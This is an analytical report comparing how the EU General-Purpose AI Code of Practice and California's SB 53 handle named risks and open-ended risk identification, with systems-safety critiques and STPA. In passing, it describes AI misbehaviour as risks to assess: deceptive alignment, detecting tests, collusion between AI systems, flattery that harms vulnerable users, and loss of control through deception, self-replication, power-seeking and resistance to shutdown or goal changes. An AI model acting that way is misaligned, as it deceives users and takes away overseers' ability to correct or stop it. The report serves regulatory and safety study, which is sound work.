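# Named Risks and Open-Ended Risk Identification in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's SB 53

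## What are the Code and SB 53, and what is the dispute about?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that AI developers can follow to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission published it in July 2025. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California statute in force since January 2026. Both respond to the concern that the most capable AI models could contribute to very large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Both also name particular dangers. The Code adds a duty to look for dangers not on its list, and it takes a close reading of SB 53 to tell whether it contains anything similar. The two documents raise an older argument from engineering about who decides which dangers to examine.

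### The EU rules

An AI model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. Many AI models do one job, such as reading number plates or flagging suspicious payments. A general-purpose AI model can do many different jobs competently, and other companies can build it into their own products. This is roughly the AI Act's definition, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* alongside the article most relevant to this report.

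The Act puts extra duties on the developers of a small group of these models, those "with systemic risk". A systemic risk is one specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the model. The definition is broad and does not list specific dangers.

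According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to the group if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A single chip performing a quadrillion operations a second would need more than three centuries to do that much work, so in practice only developers with very large computing clusters reach the threshold. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models above it.

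A developer can challenge the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and carries no systemic risk. The Commission may reject the argument. It may also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, and it can adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

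Article 55 sets four duties for these developers. They must test their models, including by deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The dispute here concerns the remaining duty, which is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether those risks stem from developing, releasing or using the model. The article does not specify which risks to assess or how to look for them. The Act leaves much of that to codes of practice, which should cover the "type and nature" of systemic risks.

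Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Of its three chapters, only the one on safety and security covers systemic risk. That chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It also requires signatories to search for other risks, a duty this report calls open-ended identification. Each signatory describes its general method in a document called the Framework. Before releasing a model, it gives a Model Report on that model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

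Signing the Code is optional. The European Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Article 55 grants a presumption of conformity to developers who meet a harmonised European standard, a technical norm that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, which gives them weaker protection. CSET's description of the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity" is therefore slightly too generous.

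Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's latest list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier copy of the same European Commission page had 28; eight small firms are no longer listed and one has joined. These changes matter little for systemic risk, because most of the smaller signatories have no model in the group and the safety chapter is irrelevant to them. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety chapter, so it counts as a signatory for systemic risk. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are not on the list.

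Article 55 still requires Meta, and every other developer that puts a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market, to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A developer that does not adhere to the Code has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and CSET expected the Code to serve as an informal measure of how thorough those means should be.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Refusing to answer an information request is punishable on its own, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can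 now inspect AI models, block market access*. A few days before enforcement began, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed other parts of the AI Act but left the classification rule and the four duties unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details about recent safety incidents, including how the two companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

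### California's SB 53

SB 53 came after a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models and to undergo annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended greater transparency. SB 53 followed that advice. A California State Assembly analysis called it a "very light-touch approach". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), with an effective date of 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

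SB 53 sets two thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU figure, though the count includes any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, including both definitions.

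Most of SB 53's risk-assessment duties fall on large developers. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk, in short, as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very large property damage from one incident of a listed kind. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. A smaller frontier developer need only issue a basic report on each new model, promptly notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. So a company could train an enormous model without having to tell the public how it looks for catastrophic risks, as long as its revenues stayed below the threshold.

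California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. For the largest developers, that is tiny compared with 3% of turnover. But California is stricter about publication. Developers must publish their frontier AI frameworks online, with redactions for such things as trade secrets and security, whereas signatories to the EU Code send their full documents to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current US state law.

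SB 53 has faced federal pressure almost since Newsom signed it. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and raised the prospect of withholding federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. California had the most to lose, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), because it had enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state. CSIS reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would override existing and future state AI laws. A draft bill from a Republican and a Democrat in the House would stop states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

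An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, however, and a draft bill has no force until Congress passes it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) still counted California, New York and Illinois among the states that have enacted frontier AI laws. California could also change the law itself. By January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but this requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

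### Hazards, risks and the dispute

The dispute over both texts depends on a few terms that safety engineers used in other industries long before anyone applied them to AI. An example makes them easier to follow. Suppose a chemical plant that makes cleaning products stores bleach and sulphuric acid in separate tanks a few metres apart. If the two mix, they give off chlorine gas, which can kill.

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, in this case two chemicals in a place where they could mix. Engineers who use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a systems safety method, define a hazard more narrowly as a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. "Acid and bleach are in the same tank" is such a state because people die if the wind is blowing towards the town.

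*Risk* also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The same two tanks pose a small risk in a desert with one delivery a year and a much larger one beside a school with a delivery every morning, though the hazard is the same in both places.

A *threat model* describes one specific way that something could go wrong. For example, a driver delivering acid connects the hose to the bleach tank because the two inlets look alike, and starts the pump. The acid and bleach react to produce toxic gas, which reaches a nearby school before anyone in the control room finds the right valve. The term comes from computer security, where the threat is normally an attacker, but AI developers also use it for accidents. The Code's term for building threat models is "risk modelling".

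A *hazard analysis*, by contrast, is a documented, systematic procedure for finding the hazards of a system in its setting of use. At the plant, a team would take the drawings and daily routines and go through every tank, pipe, valve and task, asking what happens if the wrong substance arrives, or if the right one arrives late, in too large a quantity, or not at all. Nobody needs to have imagined the confused driver beforehand, because the team would discover that possibility by asking about the wrong substance at the bleach inlet. An outsider can also check the written record to see which parts of the plant the team skipped.

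Last, a *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given place. The plant's owner might claim that the liquids are very unlikely to mix, and cite the different-sized couplings on the two inlets, the drivers' training records and the test results for the gas alarm. A regulator can then challenge any step of the argument. But if nobody noticed that the liquids could mix, the safety case will omit that risk, and may still be persuasive about everything else.

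Suppose the owner skips the hazard analysis and writes down three dangers to study: fire, explosion and burglary. The owner may study all three carefully while nobody looks at the delivery bay. Systems safety engineers object that AI developers similarly start from threats they have chosen. The dangers a developer did not think of then go unexamined, as do those it did not want to find, since a bad enough finding can delay or stop a release. CSET saw signs of this selectiveness in 2025, when it cited a report in which fewer than half of the firms reviewed had disclosed any serious testing of whether their models could help with large-scale harms such as biological or cyber terrorism. A legal list removes some of the choice, because a signatory to the Code has to assess cyber offence whether or not it would have picked that risk itself. A duty to search further is meant to cover the rest,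 but the developer carries out that search too, so how much it covers depends on how precisely the law defines the search and on whether anyone checks.

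## What do systems safety engineers object to?

Systems safety engineers object that AI developers start from threats they have chosen, and their complaint is mainly about the order of work. Before an aircraft or a nuclear plant goes into service, engineers describe the system and its surroundings, search for the ways it could do harm, and then decide what to do about each one.

### Starting from a few catastrophes

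Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, make a version of this complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a review of the safety cases that AI companies and safety researchers have proposed for the most capable models since 2024. They write that safety management in established industries always begins with scoping the system and its context and identifying the hazards. The AI safety cases focus instead on capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a CBRN weapon or might pursue its own aims with catastrophic results.

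The York researchers acknowledge that developers already do part of the work, since what AI researchers call a threat model corresponds roughly to what an international safety standard calls a "hazardous event". But there is no agreement on which events belong on the list. An influential 2024 proposal by Joshua Clymer and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it involved billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Other researchers defined it differently.

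Feakins and colleagues test these definitions on a familiar fault, goal misspecification, in which a system is given an objective that differs from what its designers wanted. A model that learns to please its users may flatter them, and flattery can reinforce prejudice or cause psychological harm. The test raises the question of whether the fault is a hazard from the start, or becomes one only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, when someone can foresee a certain number of deaths, or when the system is superintelligent and scheming. The York researchers name no authority to decide this, but they say that the people affected, including regulators and users as well as developers, need to settle how much risk to tolerate.

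They also object to the timing of AI safety cases. Most concern a finished model and the decision to release it, so the developer is mainly arguing that it looked for problems and found none. Aerospace engineers would not accept that argument for an engine. They judge its safety by the decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. An AI developer makes comparable decisions long before any release test, such as whether to remove weapons-related material from the training data or adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

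Advocates of AI safety cases often point to the method's record in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record supports the method only if developers also adopt the techniques that produced it. The objection is fair but limited, because it stops developers from citing the record in support of their own approach without showing that the approach fails.

The York paper also omits hazard identification, the step it finds missing from the literature it criticizes. Its worked example is an argument that a system will not lead to catastrophic impact. The example covers two dangers, both taken from that literature: CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while holding other aims. The paper presents them as two illustrations among many, but the example still shows only how to argue about a hazard that someone has already found.

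### Where hazard analysis belongs

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) is a better guide to the search itself. Bloomfield and Rushby, both engineers, were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they summarise ordinary practice for something like an autopilot in eight steps. Engineers first describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather and the pilots, and then write down what the system should do. The third step is a hazard analysis of the system in that environment. Engineers turn the results into safety requirements and check that these cover every hazard. Only then do they specify how the system will work, build it, verify it and, as the last step, assemble the safety case.

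Bloomfield and Rushby insist on the early steps because of the accident record. They write that modern aircraft accidents have come from safety requirements that did not cover the hazards, and none from a failure to verify that a system met its requirements. They give as an extreme example the two Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, whose designers had not dealt with the effects of a false reading from a single sensor. They cite no figures, and they presumably mean failures in aircraft systems rather than every crash. Still, the pattern is directly relevant to AI, because a model can pass every test its developer sets and cause harm that nobody thought to test for.

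Bloomfield and Rushby then looked at the safety commitments associated with the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They found a narrow focus on malicious users of very advanced future systems, and no explanation of how those dangers were selected. They proposed other dangers that don't require a malicious user, including unemployment caused by systems just good enough to replace people, poor work from systems that are not good enough, and a loss of trust in institutions. A minor risk can also become intolerable when a popular product repeats it on a vast scale. One can doubt whether unemployment belongs in a safety analysis and still accept their complaint about selection. They recommend a systematic and open assessment of hazards across a wide range of uses.

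Systems safety engineers accept some lists. Nuclear engineers, for example, design reactors against a set of worst-case events, such as the largest object that could hit the building or the largest credible tsunami. A sea wall that holds back the largest wave also holds back the smaller ones, so a short list can cover many events if somebody justifies the claim that it does. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that an adequate list for AI would be hard to draw up, because events can vary along so many dimensions. A list of separate threats lacks the sea wall's advantage in any case, because stopping a model from helping to make a pathogen does nothing to stop it from manipulating people.

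In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) is concerned about borrowing methods from computer security. Safety engineers try to stop a system from harming its surroundings, but security methods are designed to protect the system from attack. Threat modelling is therefore better suited to studying attackers than to studying harm from a system that is working as its makers intended. Khlaaf also criticises catalogues that try to list every possible harm from AI models, because they provide no procedure for finding out how those harms would arise in a particular product.

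One of her examples is an image classifier for skin cancer whose training data contained too few patients with darker skin. It is more likely to miss a cancer when a doctor uses it on such a patient. A search that began from attackers or dangerous capabilities would overlook this risk, because it involves neither. The two communities also rate severity very differently. Her scale, which draws on a US military standard, puts a single death in the top category, "catastrophic", while Clymer and colleagues required thousands.

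Khlaaf returned to the subject in 2025 with Myers West in a more polemical paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which is mainly about military AI. The paper accuses AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that they keep the vocabulary of safety engineering but replace its content. One example is using red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs, instead of established hazard analysis.

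The paper also objects to the companies' role in deciding how much risk is acceptable. It draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring a risk, and that society decides whether to accept it. He did recommend an upper limit for nuclear power, about 100 deaths a year per million people, but he based it on the risks people already accept in daily life.

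The critics agree that developers need a systematic method, but they agree less on which one. In 2023 Khlaaf called fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis, two traditional methods, unsuitable for AI because they assume that parts fail at random, while software faults come from design. In 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West listed both among the established methods that red-teaming should not displace. STPA is a natural candidate, since its inventor designed it for software-heavy systems and Khlaaf called it a necessary complement to other techniques in 2023.

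### How STPA works

Nancy Leveson developed STPA because many modern accidents happen without anything breaking. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when rental cars brought Washington state's ferries to a standstill. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, and nobody could drive off at the other end. Every device had worked as intended, so checking each part for failures would have found nothing.

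The method starts from losses and works towards their causes. The handbook's main example is an aircraft slowing down after it lands.

The analysts first ask the people with a stake in the system what they cannot accept losing. For an aircraft, the answers might include human life, the aircraft and objects on the ground. A loss must not mention a cause, so "brake failure" does not qualify. The analysts also record any loss they decide to leave out. STPA therefore also begins with a list that somebody chose, but the items are outcomes. The loss "people die" covers every route to that outcome, of which "someone uses the model to build a biological weapon" is only one.

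The analysts then identify hazards, which STPA defines more narrowly than usual as dangerous states of the whole system. One example is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. A more detailed version is that it does not slow down enough after landing. Designers must have some control over a hazard, as they do over how fast an aircraft slows but not over the wind. Leveson and Thomas suggest keeping to about seven to ten hazards at this level, because gaps are harder to spot in a long list.

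The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The flight crew send commands to an automatic brake controller, which sends commands to the wheel brakes. Information travels back up, including wheel speed and a signal from switches that detect the aircraft's weight on the wheels. The diagram can extend upwards to air traffic control and to the managers who set the crew's priorities, so the analysis treats people and organisations in the same way as machines.

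The analysts take every command in the diagram and look for unsafe control actions, which come in four kinds:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires, such as braking after landing.
- It gives a command that is dangerous in the circumstances, such as braking during take-off.
- It gives the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues too long, for instance by releasing the brakes before the aircraft has slowed.

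According to the handbook, these four categories are provably complete. Each unsafe action must also link to a hazard on the list. If the analysts find an unsafe action that links to none, they may have missed a hazard, so they revise the list. A developer who tests only for threats chosen at the start has no comparable check.

Finally, the analysts work backwards from each unsafe action to its possible causes, which gives them loss scenarios. The controller might not brake after landing, for example, because the touchdown was so gentle that the switches did not register the aircraft's weight, and the controller's data still showed it in the air. Something similar happened to a Tupolev airliner in Moscow in 2012. After a soft landing in a crosswind, the weight switches did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, did not deploy. The pilots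 assumed the reversers had deployed and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit an embankment.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) teaches the same step with the example of a spacecraft that had the reverse problem. Vibration from its unfolding legs produced a false touchdown signal, so the computer switched off the thrusters while the craft was still in the air.

Engineers write requirements from scenarios like these. For example, the brake controller must start braking within a set number of seconds of touchdown, and the record links that requirement to the unsafe action, hazard and loss it is meant to prevent. Analysts keep an unsafe action in the record even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard might fail.

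STPA does not specify who chooses the losses. Leveson and Thomas allow them to come from management, regulations or customers. A company could therefore carry out every later step perfectly and still overlook a serious harm because it left the corresponding loss out at the start.

### Five tests

None of these authors provides a checklist for judging a law or a company's Framework. This report groups what they ask for into the following five tests.

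1. **The analysts describe the system and its setting first.** All the critics share this demand. Feakins and colleagues call it the starting point of safety management, Bloomfield and Rushby make the environment their first step, and Khlaaf wants an explicit statement of the conditions under which a system should work properly. A developer fails the test if it studies a model in isolation and never describes who will use it, for what, and with which other software.

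2. **They find hazards by a documented method that others could repeat.** STPA is the clearest example, because an outsider can take the same diagram, ask the same four questions and see which commands the first team skipped. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that hazard analysis requires skill and experience, so two teams may well produce different results. What others must be able to repeat is the procedure.

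3. **The developer does not decide alone which harms count.** This test comes from the York researchers' question about who decides, and from Khlaaf and Myers West. The latter are mostly concerned with how much risk is tolerable, which is a slightly different matter, but the two decisions overlap: a company that sets its threshold at thousands of deaths has also decided that smaller accidents do not count. Bloomfield and Rushby cite British nuclear power, where a public inquiry led the safety regulator to publish how it decides which risks are tolerable.

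4. **They trace each hazard to a safeguard and keep it on a log for the system's life.** The tracing comes from Leveson and Thomas, whose method links every requirement back to a loss. The log comes from Feakins and colleagues, who want a running record of hazards and of who must act on each, from early development until the system retires. They think AI companies are in some ways well placed to keep one, since they already publish test results and system cards, the documents that describe a model's risks and safeguards at release. A system card describes one release, however, and a log would also have to show what became of each hazard afterwards.

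5. **Incidents reopen the search.** Here the sources supply the parts and the combination is an inference. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, engineers who discover a dangerous circumstance while building a system report it, and their colleagues may add a hazard and repeat the earlier checks. Feakins and colleagues add that safety evaluation continues after release. If both are right, an accident that nobody foresaw should send the analysts back to the list of hazards as well as to the faulty part.

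### The reply that a general-purpose model has no single setting

The developers' approach took shape partly in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024). The paper gave a safety case four components: objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the case holds, which left room to describe the setting. For the models of 2024, however, it suggested building on the companies' existing safety frameworks and arguing that a system was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, with tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence. A safety case that followed this advice would adopt the frameworks' focus on severe harm.

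Such an argument is attractive for a general-purpose model because the developer does not need to know where people will use it. If a model cannot help anyone make a weapon, it cannot do so in any setting. But the argument covers only the capabilities that the developer tested, and it no longer holds once a model becomes capable enough. Buhl and colleagues expected developers of more dangerous systems to argue instead that their safeguards were effective, or that the system would not use its capabilities to cause catastrophe. How well safeguards work depends heavily on the setting. A filter on the developer's own website, for example, has no effect on a copy of the model running elsewhere. As models improve, developers therefore have more need to describe where and how their models will be used, which they could skip when relying on the capability argument.

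The natural reply is that no such description is possible for a general-purpose model, which may draft a contract for one customer and answer medical questions for the next, whereas a brake controller does one job in one kind of aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept this. They say the first five of their eight steps are hard to perform on the model itself because its eventual uses are unknown, so the companies that build products on it must carry them out. They also call it plausible to plan for the worst case when the setting is unknown, which is probably the best defence of the focus on severe risks in any of these texts. But they still want developers to analyse some representative uses in detail, including everyday ones.

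Khlaaf draws a stricter conclusion from the same difficulty. She argues that without defined conditions of use, the number of possible applications makes a general model's risk "intractable" to evaluate, so evaluators should assess each intended use separately. Aviation regulators similarly certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Separate assessments work well for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, but they are much harder for a developer about to release a model to thousands of other companies, because the developer cannot list all their uses in advance, let alone assess each one.

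Developers that run their own products have less of an excuse. OpenAI, for example, operates ChatGPT, so it can describe the product, its safeguards and much of what people do with it.

The reply weakens test 1 most, because nobody can fully describe a setting that does not exist yet. It weakens test 2 less. A method such as STPA needs a system to examine, but a developer can still analyse representative uses and document how it chose them. The reply also weakens test 4 where the safeguard belongs in another company's product, because the developer can log the hazard but cannot make that company act. It does not affect tests 3 and 5, because who decides which harms count does not depend on where a model runs, and a developer that cannot foresee how people will use its model has more reason to reopen the search for risks when something goes wrong.

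## What must a signatory to the EU Code identify?

A signatory must identify the four specified systemic risks and any others it finds through its own search. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out both duties in Commitment 2 of the safety chapter, under which signatories commit to "identifying the systemic risks stemming from the model". Signatories first identify the risks (Measure 2.1) and then write scenarios for how each could occur (Measure 2.2).

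Measure 2.1 requires a signatory to conduct an open-ended search for systemic risks and to identify "the specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes this as a "two-track approach" in which the four specified risks form a "mandatory floor". A signatory must conduct the search and assess all four risks, however thoroughly it does either one.

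The signatory must do all this before it puts a model on the market, and again if it has reason to think its argument for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a material change in how people use the model. For its most capable models, it must also repeat the process at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. It can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

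### Compiling the list

A signatory starts open-ended identification by listing risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic", so a possibility is enough at this stage. It bases the list on five types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The drafters took these types from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, so the search starts out as broad as that definition.

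Appendix 1.1 also gives a dozen examples. Some concern people's rights and wellbeing: discrimination, privacy, public mental health, and freedom to speak and receive information. Others concern the economy and the state: economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power, and critical infrastructure or sectors. The rest are major accidents, environmental damage, non-human welfare, and content that is illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false. Such content includes child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

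A signatory must consider the Code's examples of risks but need not identify each one as a systemic risk. Signatories "will draw upon" the examples when they compile the list, and "will" is the verb the Code uses for its commitments. Where the drafters wanted only to illustrate, as with ways to gather information, they wrote "such as". A signatory that compiled its list without looking at the examples would therefore fall short of its commitment. But nothing in the text requires every example to go on the list, and a listed risk may still turn out not to be systemic. A signatory could consider discrimination, conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, and still have followed the Code.

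The two kinds of abusive image are slightly harder to leave out, because the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term covers. Under that definition, a signatory that considers harmful content has to consider at least these two kinds.

This interpretation is based on the Code's wording, and the AI Office could settle the matter differently, because the recitals require signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance. When in doubt, signatories must read Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. According to the European Commission, signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently.

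Suppose a signatory notices that its model, like the flattering model the York researchers discussed, tends to agree with whatever users tell it, and wonders whether this could harm people who are already unwell. Public mental health is one of the Code's examples, so the signatory has a clear reason to put the risk on its list.

### What the search must take into account

When compiling the list, a signatory must take several kinds of information into account. The first is what the Code calls "model-independent information", meaning research and data that are not tied to one model. The Code suggests web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, reviews of training data, incident databases, forecasts, interviews with experts, and surveys of or consultations with ordinary people, including vulnerable groups. In the flattery case, the signatory might read the clinical literature on delusions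 or ask users how they have come to rely on the model. These suggestions appear in Measure 3.1, which is mainly about analysing risks already identified, but Measure 2.1 requires signatories to use the same information when identifying risks.

The signatory must also use relevant information about the model itself and similar models, including what it learns from monitoring a model after release, for instance through user feedback, anonymous reports, bug bounties or patterns of use on public forums. This information also includes serious incidents and near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The incidents that signatories must report to the AI Office include deaths, serious harm to physical or mental health, serious cybersecurity breaches and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

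Including "similar models" broadens the search considerably. A similar model is any general-purpose model that the signatory assumes, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, tendencies and access to tools. It can belong to a competitor, and it doesn't need to carry systemic risk itself. A model has no record of harm before it reaches the market, so a signatory preparing its first release has to rely largely on the records of other models.

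Finally, the signatory must consider relevant information from the AI Office, from the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts that advises it, and from other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The Code gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example. These bodies can send information to a signatory directly or publish it. The AI Office can therefore alert every signatory to a new risk without amending the Code. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to consider the warning, but not to agree with it.

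The recitals add that signatories should extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends when they identify risks. So a signatory should consider both how flattery affects the model's current users and how it would affect people if many more used the model.

### Deciding which risks are systemic

The next step is to analyse the relevant characteristics of each risk on the list, such as its sources and its nature.

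Appendix 1.3 gives a non-exhaustive list of 37 possible sources of systemic risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as planning over long periods or working out that someone is testing the model. Ten are propensities, or behavioral tendencies, such as discriminatory bias, making things up, or colluding with other AI systems. The other thirteen concern how developers release a model and where people use it. They include the tools it can access, the number of users, how easily someone could remove its safeguards, and the vulnerability of the social or ecological environment. For flattery, the signatory would probably consider the model's tendency to use its abilities in harmful ways, how many people talk to it, and how vulnerable those people are.

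The nature of the risk matters more for the outcome. Appendix 1.2 gives three "essential characteristics", all from the AI Act's definition:

1. **The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.** These are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Flattery may fail here, because older and weaker models flatter people too. The signatory could still conclude that its model poses a distinct risk, if, for example, only the most advanced models can sustain a convincing relationship with someone for months.

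2. **The risk has a significant impact on the Union market.** This is wider than it sounds, because under the Act the impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to people and society. A flattering model with many millions of users could meet this condition even if nobody lost any money.

3. **The impact can spread at scale across the value chain.** If other companies build the model into companion apps or tutoring software, its flattery may reach their users as well.

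Appendix 1.2 says that these characteristics "inform" identification, but it does not explicitly exclude a risk that lacks one of them. The word "essential" and the references to the Act strongly suggest that such a risk is excluded, and Gardhouse and colleagues treat all three characteristics as criteria that a risk must meet.

The drafters called the requirement that a risk be "specific" the core component of the Act's definition. Their statement appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They also urged the Commission to declare that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

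Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, see no clear reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or invented facts should count as systemic only when they come from the most advanced systems, since many models can cause them. The Code lists harmful manipulation as one of its four specified risks, so a signatory never has to ask whether it is specific to the most advanced systems, but discrimination and invented facts must pass that test to count as systemic.

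Non-consensual intimate images raise the same difficulty. Grok produced these images at scale on the social network X, which Hacker and colleagues cite as a nearly perfect example of a systemic risk that arises from building a model into a large platform. Yet much less advanced models can also make them. A signatory could therefore draw on the example, as Appendix 1.1 requires, and then decide that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

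Appendix 1.2 also lists six "contributing characteristics". A risk has them if it:

- grows with the model's capabilities;
- grows with its reach;
- can materialise faster than anyone can respond;
- can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction;
- is difficult or impossible to reverse;
- allows a few people or events to do disproportionate damage.

These characteristics can strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic, but the Code does not specify how many a risk needs or how to weigh them. The risk from flattery clearly grows with a model's reach, but it is less like the risk of a pandemic that one person could start.

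Under Measure 2.1, the signatory then decides which of the listed risks are systemic. The measure sets no minimum number of risks that the signatory must find.

### The four specified systemic risks

The signatory does not apply any of these steps to the four specified risks, because the drafters had already considered the types, nature and sources of risk, along with international approaches, when they chose the four. It has to identify the CBRN risk even for a model that it believes to be very poor at chemistry, and it can present the evidence for that belief when it analyses the risk.

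Appendix 1.4 defines the four as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** risks from enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials. This includes making it significantly easier for malicious people to get started, or significantly increasing the damage they could do. The definition covers every stage from design and acquisition to release and use.

- **Loss of control:** the danger that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include a mismatch between the model's behaviour and human intentions or values, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking, resistance to changes in its goals, and creating or improving other AI systems without human direction.

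- **Cyber offence:** risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical infrastructure. As with CBRN, this includes significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or increasing their impact, for instance by automating the discovery of software flaws or by running many attacks at once.

- **Harmful manipulation:** the danger that a model makes possible the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", either across large populations or among people who take high-stakes decisions. The means are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly in long exchanges and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence. The definition mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, including exploitation based on protected characteristics.

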